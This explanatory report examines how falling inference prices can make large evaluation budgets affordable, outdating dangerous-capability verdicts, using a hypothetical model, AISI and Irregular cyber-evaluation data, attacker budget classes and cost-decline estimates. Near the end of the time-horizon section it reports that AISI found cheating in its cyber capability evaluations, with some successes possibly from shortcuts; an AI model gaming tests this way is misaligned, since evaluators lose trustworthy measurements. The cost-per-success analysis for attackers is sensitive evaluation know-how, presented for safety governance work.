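# How falling AI inference prices make large evaluation budgets affordable, and what that means for capability thresholds

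## How can a safety test go out of date when the model has not changed?

Before releasing a large AI model, its developer usually tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The result depends on both the model and how much computation the testers let it use, and computation costs money. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of five to ten each year. In September 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling by a factor of thirteen each year. So an amount of computation that testers dismissed as unrealistically expensive can become affordable even though the model has not changed.

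### Tokens, budgets and thresholds

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The investment firm BOND cites OpenAI's figure that 100 tokens is about 75 English words. Running a model after it has been trained on data is called inference, and users pay for it by the token. Providers usually quote prices per million tokens, with a higher rate for output (the text the model writes) than for the text it reads. In December 2025, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, OpenAI charged $14 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2 and $168 for the Pro version.

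The cost of a task is the number of tokens it uses multiplied by the price per token, and these can move in opposite directions. OpenAI charged more per token for GPT-5.2 than for its predecessor but argued that complex jobs would cost less because the new model needed fewer tokens.

An inference budget is the most that one attempt at a task may use, whether in tokens, money or time. Testers have to set one, since a run must stop somewhere. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that these caps keep tests affordable and comparable, and that they did little harm while most models got stuck early and wasted any extra budget. Recent models make better use of extra budget, at least on cyber tasks. A model's capability curve plots its success rate against its budget, and it may climb a long way before reaching a plateau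 where more budget stops helping. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that a score at one fixed budget is enough for most purposes if the curve flattens early, but tells you less if the curve keeps rising.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. Many large developers publish their thresholds in a document called a safety framework. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes these frameworks as nested if-then commitments. If tests place a model above a threshold, the developer must take a step it specified in advance, such as limiting access to verified users or, at a higher threshold, not releasing the model to the public.

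An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that make it up, anyone can download and run, and nobody can recall the copies once they are downloaded. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can tighten its filters after release, watch how people use it, or switch it off.

### One model, two budgets

Heron, a hypothetical model, costs $10 per million tokens. Its developer has set a threshold for a dangerous skill at success in half of all attempts on a set of test tasks. Testers first allow $100 per attempt, which buys 10 million tokens, and Heron fails every time. They then allow $10,000 per attempt, which buys a billion tokens, and Heron succeeds in 60% of attempts.

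They have to decide which of these to record as the result. They reason that nobody likely to misuse the skill would pay $10,000 for a single try with a 40% chance of getting nothing, so they judge the larger budget unrealistic and record Heron as below the threshold. The developer then releases it with ordinary safeguards.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* mentions a recent model that used up to a billion tokens rebuilding existing software from scratch, work that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

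Heron's testers were also careful to run the expensive version of the test. If they had stopped at $100, they could not have told whether a failing model lacked the skill or ran out of budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about failures in general, and AISI treats any score taken while the curve is still rising as a lower bound. A verdict based on the $100 run alone might have been wrong from the start, but this example assumes that Heron's verdict was right when it was made.

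What would have to change for it to stop being right? The verdict joins a statement about Heron to a statement about the world. The statement about Heron is that a billion tokens are enough for the tasks and 10 million are not. The statement about the world is that a billion of Heron's tokens cost more than the relevant people would pay. Write *N* for the tokens a successful attempt needs, *p* for the price per token, and *B* for the affordable budget, meaning the most that a stated kind of user would pay for one attempt. The verdict stands as long as

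*N* × *p* > *B*.

On release day the left side is $10,000. If the right side is $100, there is a 100-fold gap, and how long the test stays current depends on how long that gap lasts.

*N* is less fixed than the weights, because users find better prompts and tools, and anyone holding open weights can train the model further. For this reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could get from it through such training, and would treat it as crossing a threshold at a lower level of measured ability than a closed model.

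The other complication is that the gap may be narrower than it looks. Irregular, a security company that ran tests alongside AISI, proposes measuring cost per success: the money spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked. For Heron at $10,000 an attempt that comes to about $16,700. Now suppose its true success rate at $100 is one in 150 rather than zero. A patient user could then expect a success for $15,000 by making many cheap attempts, which is slightly *better* than the expensive route. Testers who made 20 attempts at $100 would still see nothing but failures about seven times in eight. (All this assumes the user can recognize a success when it comes, which is true of some tasks and not of others.)

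### Three ways a budget comes within reach

**Heron itself gets cheaper to run.** Its provider cuts the price, or newer chips do the same arithmetic for less money. If the price drops from $10 to 50 cents per million tokens, the billion-token attempt costs $500, with the same weights, token count and 60% success rate.

The evidence for this kind of change is easy to get from a price list or, for an open-weight model, from the going rate for renting the hardware to run it. If the testers recorded Heron's curve in tokens, they can multiply the token counts by the new price without testing it again. If the test report records only "failed at $100", that calculation is impossible and Heron has to be retested. This is a practical reason to favor Brown's proposal in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that evaluators report performance against compute and that developers update their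 frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use.

How a developer can respond to the new price depends on how it released the model. If the weights are closed, it can add safeguards as the price approaches the affordable budget. If they are open, it had to consider later prices before release. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord argued that heavy inference costs would make open-weight models less dangerous and stolen weights less valuable, because anyone who obtains the weights must still pay to run the model. That seems right, but the protection weakens as the price falls.

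**A newer model does the same work for less money.** Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives a harmless example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% of them right. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low setting needed about 5 million. Token use fell nearly ninefold in eight months, but each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold.

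Suppose a successor to Heron handles the dangerous tasks with 20 million tokens at $25 per million. An attempt costs $500 again, but tracking prices would not reveal the change, because Heron's price is the same and token prices in general have risen. Only a test of the new model would reveal it. The remedy should also apply to the new model, since Heron still costs $10,000 an attempt and withdrawing it would achieve very little. Heron's test verdict is still literally correct, but people can no longer take it as reassurance that the skill is out of ordinary reach.

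A successor is harder to deal with when it comes from a different developer, perhaps one with no framework. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers and found that most major makers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had not publicly said which misusers they plan for.

People who run benchmarks have expected this for a while. When an early version of OpenAI's o3 did unexpectedly well on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* noted that it cost $27 a task even in its low-compute mode, while a person would solve one for about $5. It called this not yet economical but told readers to plan for that to change fairly soon. A year later, *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* put the cost of o3's 88% score at roughly $4,500 a task and described GPT-5.2's gains in computational efficiency as stark. A tester who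 ruled out spending $4,500 a task would have been right in December 2024, but that judgment would soon have been out of date.

**Users become willing to spend more.** *B* rises while *N* and *p* stay the same, because success has become more valuable or people have grown used to larger bills. Ord noticed an early sign in 2025, when OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the version of its model that used the most inference. Until then, everyone could get the same quality of help for about a dollar a day.

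Neither a model test nor a price list can detect this change. The evidence is in subscription tiers, invoices and whatever can be learned about criminals' finances. The remedy is to revise the budget that the framework assumes. That budget is a judgment about people, and developers' judgments can differ widely. Magic, an AI company whose policy is included in Zhang's survey, assumes a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million to spend on compute. That would pay for a hundred attempts with Heron at the full $10,000 each. If Heron's testers had started from Magic's assumption, they would have put Heron over the threshold on release day, using the same measurements.

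These changes also multiply. If Heron's price falls fivefold, an attempt costs $2,000. If users have meanwhile become willing to spend $2,000 per attempt instead of $100, the hundredfold gap is gone. An analyst who tracked only prices would compare $2,000 with the $100 in the test report and wrongly conclude that a twentyfold gap remained.

### Unrealistic for whom?

Heron's testers called $10,000 unrealistic without saying for whom. Zhang observes that what is realistic depends on the actor, which matters here because some actors could afford Heron's large budget all along.

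The research organization RAND uses a scale of five attacker classes, each with a ceiling on what it might spend on one operation. The scale appears most recently in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Dividing each ceiling by the cost of an attempt gives the number of attempts that class could buy before and after the cost fell to $500.

| Attacker class | Budget for one operation | Attempts at $10,000 | Attempts at $500 |
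|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | $1,000 | 0 | 2 |
| Individual professional | $10,000 | 1 | 20 |
| Crime syndicate | $1 million | 100 | 2,000 |
| Leading state agency, standard operation | $10 million | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Top state agency, top-priority operation | $1 billion | 100,000 | 2 million |

These are upper limits. RAND drew up the scale for attackers who steal AI companies' secrets, and each budget has to cover the whole operation, including staff. Still, a state agency could have made a thousand attempts on the day of Heron's release, so Heron was never below the threshold for states. Cheaper inference changes their position only a little, while the amateur goes from no attempts to two.

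Small groups fall in between, and for them the original verdict was already doubtful. Zhang draws on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. With that sum, plotters could make five attempts with Heron at the old price and a hundred at the new one, if they bought nothing else.

A capability may be limited to well-funded users for only a short time, though how long has to be measured. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several general measures. A hobbyist may still be unable to repeat Heron's expensive run at home a year later, even if money is no longer a limit, because a machine writing 100 tokens a second would need nearly four months to write a billion.

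Some frameworks already set different thresholds for different groups. Anthropic's, as Zhang quotes it, distinguishes people with "basic technical backgrounds" from "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under such rules, a price cut alone could turn Heron from a concern about teams into a concern about individuals, and the safeguards chosen at release would be aimed at the wrong group.

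## How much does a model's measured ability depend on the budget?

Heron failed every attempt with a budget of 10 million tokens and succeeded in 60% of attempts with a budget of a billion. These two results don't show how it performs with budgets in between, which more users will be able to afford as prices fall. Evaluators have recently begun to measure how real models perform across the whole range of budgets, and the shape of the curve differs greatly between kinds of task.

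### One long attempt or many short ones

A model can use a large budget on one long attempt, in which it tries something, looks at the result, fixes its mistakes and carries on. Researchers call this serial use of tokens. In parallel use, the model makes many separate attempts, each starting from scratch.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With a 2% success rate, 35 attempts give about an even chance and 115 give about 90%. But if *p* is zero because each attempt is too short to finish the job, more attempts won't help. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) found that successful runs on any one task tend to need similar numbers of tokens. A run that stops well short of that number will nearly always fail, so many short runs are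 a poor substitute for one long run. The patient user who bought many $100 attempts with Heron was counting on an occasional early success, which may never happen on a long task.

### Reading a capability curve

Testers usually plot capability against tokens on a logarithmic axis, where steps of equal width multiply the budget by the same number. The step from 1 million to 10 million tokens is as wide as the one from 10 million to 100 million, although the second adds ten times as many tokens. A straight line here means that every tenfold increase in budget adds the same number of percentage points. Each further point therefore takes more tokens than the one before, even though the line looks like steady progress.

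If Heron's curve is straight between its two test budgets, its score rises 30 points for each tenfold increase in budget and passes the 50% threshold at about 460 million tokens. That many tokens cost about $4,600, less than half the sum that the testers dismissed as unrealistic.

METR distinguishes the score a model reaches at a fixed expenditure from the expenditure it needs to reach a fixed score. Reading the curve upward from a budget gives the first, and reading across from a score gives the second. A capability threshold requires the second, which gives the *N* in the inequality for Heron's verdict. That expenditure is finite only if the model can reach the score at some budget.

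If tokens become ten times cheaper, the same budget buys ten times as many. On Heron, this would raise the success rate at $1,000 per attempt from 30% to 60%. Where the success rate has plateaued, the price cut would save money but not raise it further.

### Tests with caps of 5 to 100 million tokens

In its June 2026 paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI measured these curves for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The main experiment covered six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five of these benchmarks. Results on the other two, both security benchmarks, came from earlier AISI tests of a partly different group of models.

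Each model made five attempts at every task. In the main experiment it did so under two conditions. In one, the model was told whether each answer was right, while in the other it was told only that the answer had been saved. In both, it could revise and resubmit up to 999 times. The token caps ranged from 5 million for written questions to 100 million for a simulated attack on a company network, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. When a run grew longer than the model could handle at once, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary.

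For the five main benchmarks, the paper compares the score at the highest budget in the usual published range with the score at the new cap. The "per tenfold" column in the table below divides each gain by the number of tenfold steps between those two budgets, which makes the slopes comparable.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold | Models still improving at the cap |
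|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line computer work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 | Three of six |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 | Mostly newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 | One or two of six |
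| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 | None |

TerminalBench and HealthBench both show small gains, but for different reasons. TerminalBench's usual budget was already close to the cap, which left little room for improvement. Its scores were still rising with budget. HealthBench's budget rose more than 600-fold with almost no effect on scores. The measured gain depends heavily on the starting budget. AISI measured from 1 million tokens instead and reported a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks.

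These averages are rough. The FrontierMath set had only twelve problems, so each one is worth about eight percentage points, and the gain varied between models by about as much as the average gain.

### Where the curves flatten

The paper counts a curve as flat if, over the last doubling of the budget, the score rose at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase in budget. By that measure, all ten models tested on a set of 71 short security tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the simulated network attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The two that had stopped were the oldest, which got stuck early, and the newest, which had already completed most of the steps. A score can therefore plateau either because the model can't get any further or because it has little of the test left to complete.

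On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, but the models used little of the larger budget. Almost every run ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and a model answering a medical question without tools has little to check against. A different set-up might still produce higher scores with the larger budget. If a dangerous skill did level off this early, cheaper tokens would barely change its measured level, and the result of a modest test could remain valid for years.

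Being able to check the work does not guarantee that scores rise with the budget either. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), an agent tried to improve another model by training it further. On the hardest mathematics test, about 14 million extra tokens yielded one more solved problem, which could have been chance. The agent had used them to refine its initial strategy when it needed a better one.

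Even where scores keep rising with budget, the gains tend to shrink. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and compared them with making independent attempts and keeping the best. The best of ten attempts should beat a separate single attempt ten times out of eleven, so this method improves at a constant rate for each tenfold increase in budget. Several agents improved faster than that at small budgets, presumably because they could build on their earlier work, but their gains per tenfold increase shrank as the budgets grew.

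### How much help the tests give

Telling the model which of its answers are wrong can account for much of the gain from repeated attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that feedback had no significant effect on eventual success. The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later changed that answer.

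All the security results included feedback. This is fairly realistic, since software often shows whether an attempt worked. It would be much less realistic for open-ended expert work, where a user may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. Most of these curves come from tasks that a computer can mark, so they are weak evidence about dangerous skills that can't be marked this way.

The same caution applies to running attempts in parallel. When the researchers split the full budget among ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro it rose by only three percentage points, and some of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten attempts than with one long one. Splitting the budget began to help at around 220,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only above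 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress.

### What a run costs

In its March 2026 work with Irregular, AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt at a set of security tasks. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. The average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so most of the expense of such testing comes from repeating it over many tasks.

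Runs can end early, and the average run used fewer tokens than the 50 million the cap allowed. Dividing $10 by 50 million tokens therefore gives a price that is too low, 20 cents per million. The $60 maximum is a safer figure for planning the cost of a full-length run.

Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* corrects an overestimate of the cost of a 100-million-token run with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The $12,500 estimate had priced every token at the output rate of $125 per million, but much of a long run is the model rereading its own history, which is charged at the input rate of $25 per million. AISI reported a cost of roughly $85 for a run of that length with a model in Anthropic's cheaper Opus 4 series. Heron's single price of $10 per million hides the difference between input and output prices, and a real test report would need to record the two separately.

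### Why cost per success falls and then rises

For an attacker who can retry, the cost per success matters more than the cost per run. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* calculates the cost per success for two security tasks. On the first, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, so a success cost $224 on average. On the second, it succeeded in about 4% of runs at about $40 per run, so a success cost $965. Both amounts are within the $1,000 that RAND's scale gives an amateur for a whole operation, even though the model would seem barely able to do either task if judged by success rate alone.

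On the second task, the successful runs cost $7.15 on average. Nearly all the money went to failed runs that reached the 1,000-turn limit. If every successful run had finished within $10, stopping all runs at $10 would have cut the cost per success from $965 to $240 or less.

Cost per success first falls and then rises as the budget grows. With a very small budget, almost no run finishes, so the total cost is divided among few successes. A larger budget lets more runs finish. Beyond some point, most of the runs that were going to succeed have done so, and extra tokens mainly prolong runs in which the model has made a fatal error or met a problem it cannot solve. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on difficult tasks. Testers who calculate cost per success only at their largest budget can therefore make a skill look more expensive than it is. The lowest cost per success at any budget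 is the fairer figure to compare with what a user could afford.

The measure assumes that a failed attempt has no consequence beyond the tokens it uses. Irregular points out that against a closely watched target, one failure may alert the defenders and lead them to block that route, so the chance of succeeding in the first few tries matters more than the average cost.

Cost per success can also differ widely between models. In *OpenRUA* (2026), where AI agents controlled robots, it ranged from $11.20 to $93.30 across three models, and the model with the cheapest tokens was not the cheapest to use. Setting GPT-6 Astra to reason harder made it write more per turn but lowered the average cost of an attempt from $11.80 to $10.

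### Longer jobs need more tokens

Much of the rise in a capability curve occurs simply because bigger tasks take more work. For 211 software tasks and 78 security tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any tested agent used to solve the task. The relation is roughly a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

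AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. From a minute to an hour, these figures rise roughly a thousandfold, while the exponent implies a rise of at most sixtyfold, so they are useful only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that experts' difficulty ratings only weakly predicted how many tokens individual tasks used, in a set of 500 software tasks. About 7% of the tasks that experts estimated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they estimated at over an hour. Human time predicts token use better across the whole range from minutes to weeks than within a narrow part of it.

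Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* tests models on long tasks in which they rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines almost perfectly in 14 hours, for $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer would have needed 2 to 17 weeks. Another run took 19 days and cost $2,600. A limit of $1 to $10, which Epoch AI describes as common, would have stopped both runs near the beginning. The models had probably seen some of the original programs in training, which may have made the work easier.

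A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested could complete the simulated network attack on fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, but its earlier *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimated 14 hours, so the human times are uncertain.

### Larger budgets make progress look faster

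Evaluators often summarize progress with a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses an 80% success rate and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. It estimated in February 2026 that the horizon for security tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI kept the cap low so that the best models would not solve nearly every task.

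A larger token budget also makes progress look faster. For models released in the year to July 2026, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten an eight-month doubling time to five months. At the frontier, the larger budget raised the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

The trend is steeper because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. Across most of the benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving tasks more reliably. They also used fewer tokens on some tasks. According to the paper's fitted trend, output tokens per solved security task fell about fourfold between the oldest and newest models, which were released a year apart. On tasks that every model could solve, they fell about 2.5-fold. There was no clear drop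 on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reaches a somewhat different conclusion. It finds that curves shift upward over time and models can use ever larger budgets, but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. In AISI's own comparison, newer models had clearly steeper curves on security tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but not on the other three benchmarks.

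The 60% figure is also less certain than the finding that larger budgets help. The longest security task AISI used to estimate its horizons takes a person 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so some recorded successes may have come from shortcuts.

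## How fast has the cost of a given level of capability fallen?

A capability curve shows how many tokens a model like Heron needs to pass a threshold. When that many tokens will become affordable depends on how fast costs fall. Published estimates range from almost no fall to a factor of 900 a year, and much of the disagreement is due to the studies measuring different things.

The relevant cost for a capability threshold is the cost at fixed capability, which is the lowest cost of reaching a given score on a given test with any model available at the time. Someone who wants a dangerous task done has no reason to keep using an older model such as Heron if a newer one does it for less. Of the two studies that measure this cost most directly, one estimates that it falls by a factor of five to ten per year, and the other by a factor of thirteen.

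Researchers report these rates in different units, but all convert to an annual price factor, *r*. If *r* = 10, a task that costs $1,000 today will cost $100 a year from now. When the cost falls by a fraction *q* every quarter, *r* = 1/(1 − *q*)⁴. When it halves every *h* months, *r* = 2^(12/*h*). Economists often report *g*, the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of the price, in which case *r* = e^*g*.

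### The cheapest way to reach a score

The factor of thirteen comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI that covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score, Roodman finds the lowest cost of reaching it at successive dates, using any model, reasoning setting or token budget. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter. After four quarters, 0.53⁴, or about 8%, of the original cost remains, so *r* ≈ 13.

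How fast cost fell depended on the subject and, much more, on how recently models had first reached the score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that cost fell by a factor (*r*) of 7 to 10 a year for game puzzles and 16 to 19 for mathematics. When models have only just reached a score, its cost falls by 66% a quarter (*r* = 75), compared with 32% a quarter (*r* = 4.7) two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because the first company to reach a level can briefly charge extra for it, until competitors catch up.

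If the slowdown between those two points is steady, the cost of achieving a newly reached score falls about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. The cost of a particular score can fall even faster. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, became 725 times cheaper in under 18 months.

This matters for safety tests because the dangerous skills that worry testers of a leading model are usually new. If such skills follow the same pattern, the average of 13 understates how fast the cost falls in the first year after a test and overstates it for later years. They may not, since the five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, not hacking or weapons work. Roodman and Bye also say that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market, and they warn against reading their numbers as exact.

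Nils Lehr, a reader of the summary, also objected that AI companies make large losses, so part of the fall in prices may come from investors subsidizing users rather than from cheaper technology. This matters less for capability thresholds than for economics, because a criminal also pays the subsidized price. But it makes the trend harder to project, since a company can end a subsidy.

### A trend fitted to many models

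Gundlach and colleagues, at MIT, got their factor of five to ten by a different method. They took the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs and multiplied it by archived prices from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tracks the price and performance of AI models. This gave the cost of running a whole benchmark on each model at various dates between April 2024 and November 2025. They then fitted the equation

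log(cost) = *a* + *b* × logit(score) + *c* × *t*,

where *t* is time in years and logit(score) is ln(score/(1 − score)). The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 60%. The coefficient *c* is the yearly change in log cost among models with the same score, so with natural logarithms *r* = e^(−*c*).

Their main results use only models on the price-performance frontier. They dropped any model that scored worse and cost more than an earlier one, reasoning that a cost-conscious buyer would not choose it.

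| Benchmark | *r*, frontier models | 90% interval | *r*, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6 |

The last row is the most interesting for safety because fixing software is the closest of the three to the long tasks on which large budgets make a difference. It is also the weakest, because the estimate rests on 13 data points and its interval is wide enough to include no fall in cost.

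Gundlach and colleagues also fitted separate trends for different ranges of score. On GPQA Diamond, *r* was 31 in the highest range and only 1.7 in the lowest. Between 40% and 60%, the cost dropped so suddenly that no trend fitted well. They suspect that different technical or economic forces affect more capable models. The difference could also be the age effect that Roodman and Bye describe, because models have reached most of the high scores only recently. The data don't separate the two explanations, but under either, the costs of the newest capabilities fall fastest.

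### Earlier estimates and their extremes

In March 2025, Epoch AI published an estimate based on the price per token. Epoch used the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks as milestones and tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match each one. The factor by which that price fell per year, *r*, ranged from 9 to 900 depending on the milestone, and was 40 for matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond.

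The top of that range rests on very little data. The steepest trend in the price table is for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, and it is fitted to four successively cheaper models released between May and December 2024. The price fell from $7.50 to 12 cents per million tokens, roughly 60-fold in seven months. The factor of about 900 comes from extending the fitted trend to a full year. At the slow end, the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on a leaderboard based on users' votes fell from $2 to 7 cents over 19 months. Epoch AI noted at the time that the fastest falls were all recent and might not last.

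Costs fell similarly fast on programming tests. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, the cost of a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, so *r* was about 64. This estimate is sensitive to how the trend line is fitted. Reasonable methods give halving times between 1.7 and 2.4 months, and even this small difference changes the annual factor from about 150 to 33.

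Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 coding exercises, has only about a year of data, and the same methods give estimates of *r* ranging from 31 to over 3,000. Annual rates estimated from short records warrant a lot of caution, especially rates above 100.

### A price index for the whole market

Statistical agencies face a similar problem whenever a product improves quickly. The simplest solution is a matched-model index, which follows the price of each product from month to month and ignores a new product until its second month on sale. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks software prices this way. The alternative is a quality-adjusted index, which estimates how price depends on quality and uses that estimate to calculate how the price of a fixed level of quality has changed.

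*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a matched-model index and a quality-adjusted index for AI models sold by the token. The data include 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models, and 4,605 benchmark scores that Zhu combined into a single capability number per model. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by about 7% a year, and the quality-adjusted index by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. These declines are equivalent to annual factors of 1.07 and 1.7, far below the other estimates.

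To see how the adjustment works, suppose the average model costs $2 per million tokens in both January and December, but December's models are one step higher on the capability scale. If models one step higher usually cost 75% more, a model of January's quality should now sell for $2/1.75, or about $1.14. The quality-adjusted price has fallen by 43%, although the average price has not changed.

In Zhu's data, list prices rose slightly on average, by 0.07 a year in logs. Rising capability was equivalent to a price fall of 0.58 a year, so the price of a given level of capability fell by 0.51 a year. All of this fall therefore came from better models arriving at similar prices, and half of it occurred in February and September 2025, with the arrival of models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. In the three months with the largest falls, the prices of models already on sale hardly changed.

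Gundlach and colleagues also found only one closed model in their data whose price changed after release. Some older open models became more expensive, generally because the cheapest hosts stopped offering them.

If Heron's price falls 7% a year, its $10 per million tokens becomes $9.30 after one year, and its $10,000 attempt still costs $9,300. The greater concern is a successor, which is much more likely than a drop in Heron's own price to bring the skill within reach.

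Zhu found no fall in the quality-adjusted index from January to July 2026. The net change was a rise of 0.05 in logs, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. Seven months is a short time for a series that moves in jumps, so this may be a gap between jumps or the start of a slowdown.

Other studies of list prices also find slow declines. An OECD index that Zhu cites fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, which makes *r* about 2.4. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorted models into tiers and found that prices halved every 1.1 years in the economy tier (*r* = 1.9) and every 1.55 years in the middle tier (*r* = 1.6). It found no clear trend in flagship prices.

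Du's method is likely to show a slow price decline because it sorts models into tiers largely by price. Economy models, for example, are those priced below 50 cents per million input tokens. When a capability moves from a $4 model to a 40-cent one, it changes tier, and neither tier's trend shows the tenfold drop.

| Estimate | Period | What it follows | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Since 2023 | Cheapest way to reach a score, per question | 13 |
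| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Frontier models, per benchmark run | 5 to 10 |
| WeirdML | Mid-2023 to mid-2025 | Cheapest model reaching a score, per task | about 64 |
| Epoch AI | Up to March 2025 | Cheapest model reaching a score, per token | 9 to 900 |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted | January 2025 to July 2026 | Benchmarked models on sale, per token | 1.7 |
| Zhu, matched-model | January 2025 to July 2026 | Models already on sale, per token | 1.07 |
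| Du, economy tier | 2020 to 2026 | List prices within a tier, per token | 1.9 |

### Counting tokens or counting tasks

Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses a million tokens on a task, so the task costs $10. A second model reaches the same score at $2 per million tokens, but it reasons at length and uses 3 million. Its tokens cost a fifth as much, but the task still costs $6. A third model costs $4 per million tokens and uses only 250,000, so the task costs $1 even though its tokens are twice the price of the second model's.

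Gundlach and colleagues give the step from the first model to the second as one reason why their rates are lower than Epoch AI's from 2025. Reasoning models, which spread during the period they studied, can have cheap tokens and still be expensive to use because they write so many. A study that counts only the price per token then exaggerates the fall in the cost of a task. (Their other reasons are that they left out the market's earliest period, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and that they had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.)

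More recently, token prices may have understated how fast the cost of a given level of capability has fallen. GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's score on FrontierMath with about a ninth of the tokens, though at a higher price per token, and AISI found that newer models used fewer tokens for each security task they solved. An index of token prices would miss those savings, which may partly explain why Zhu's rates for 2025 and 2026 are so low.

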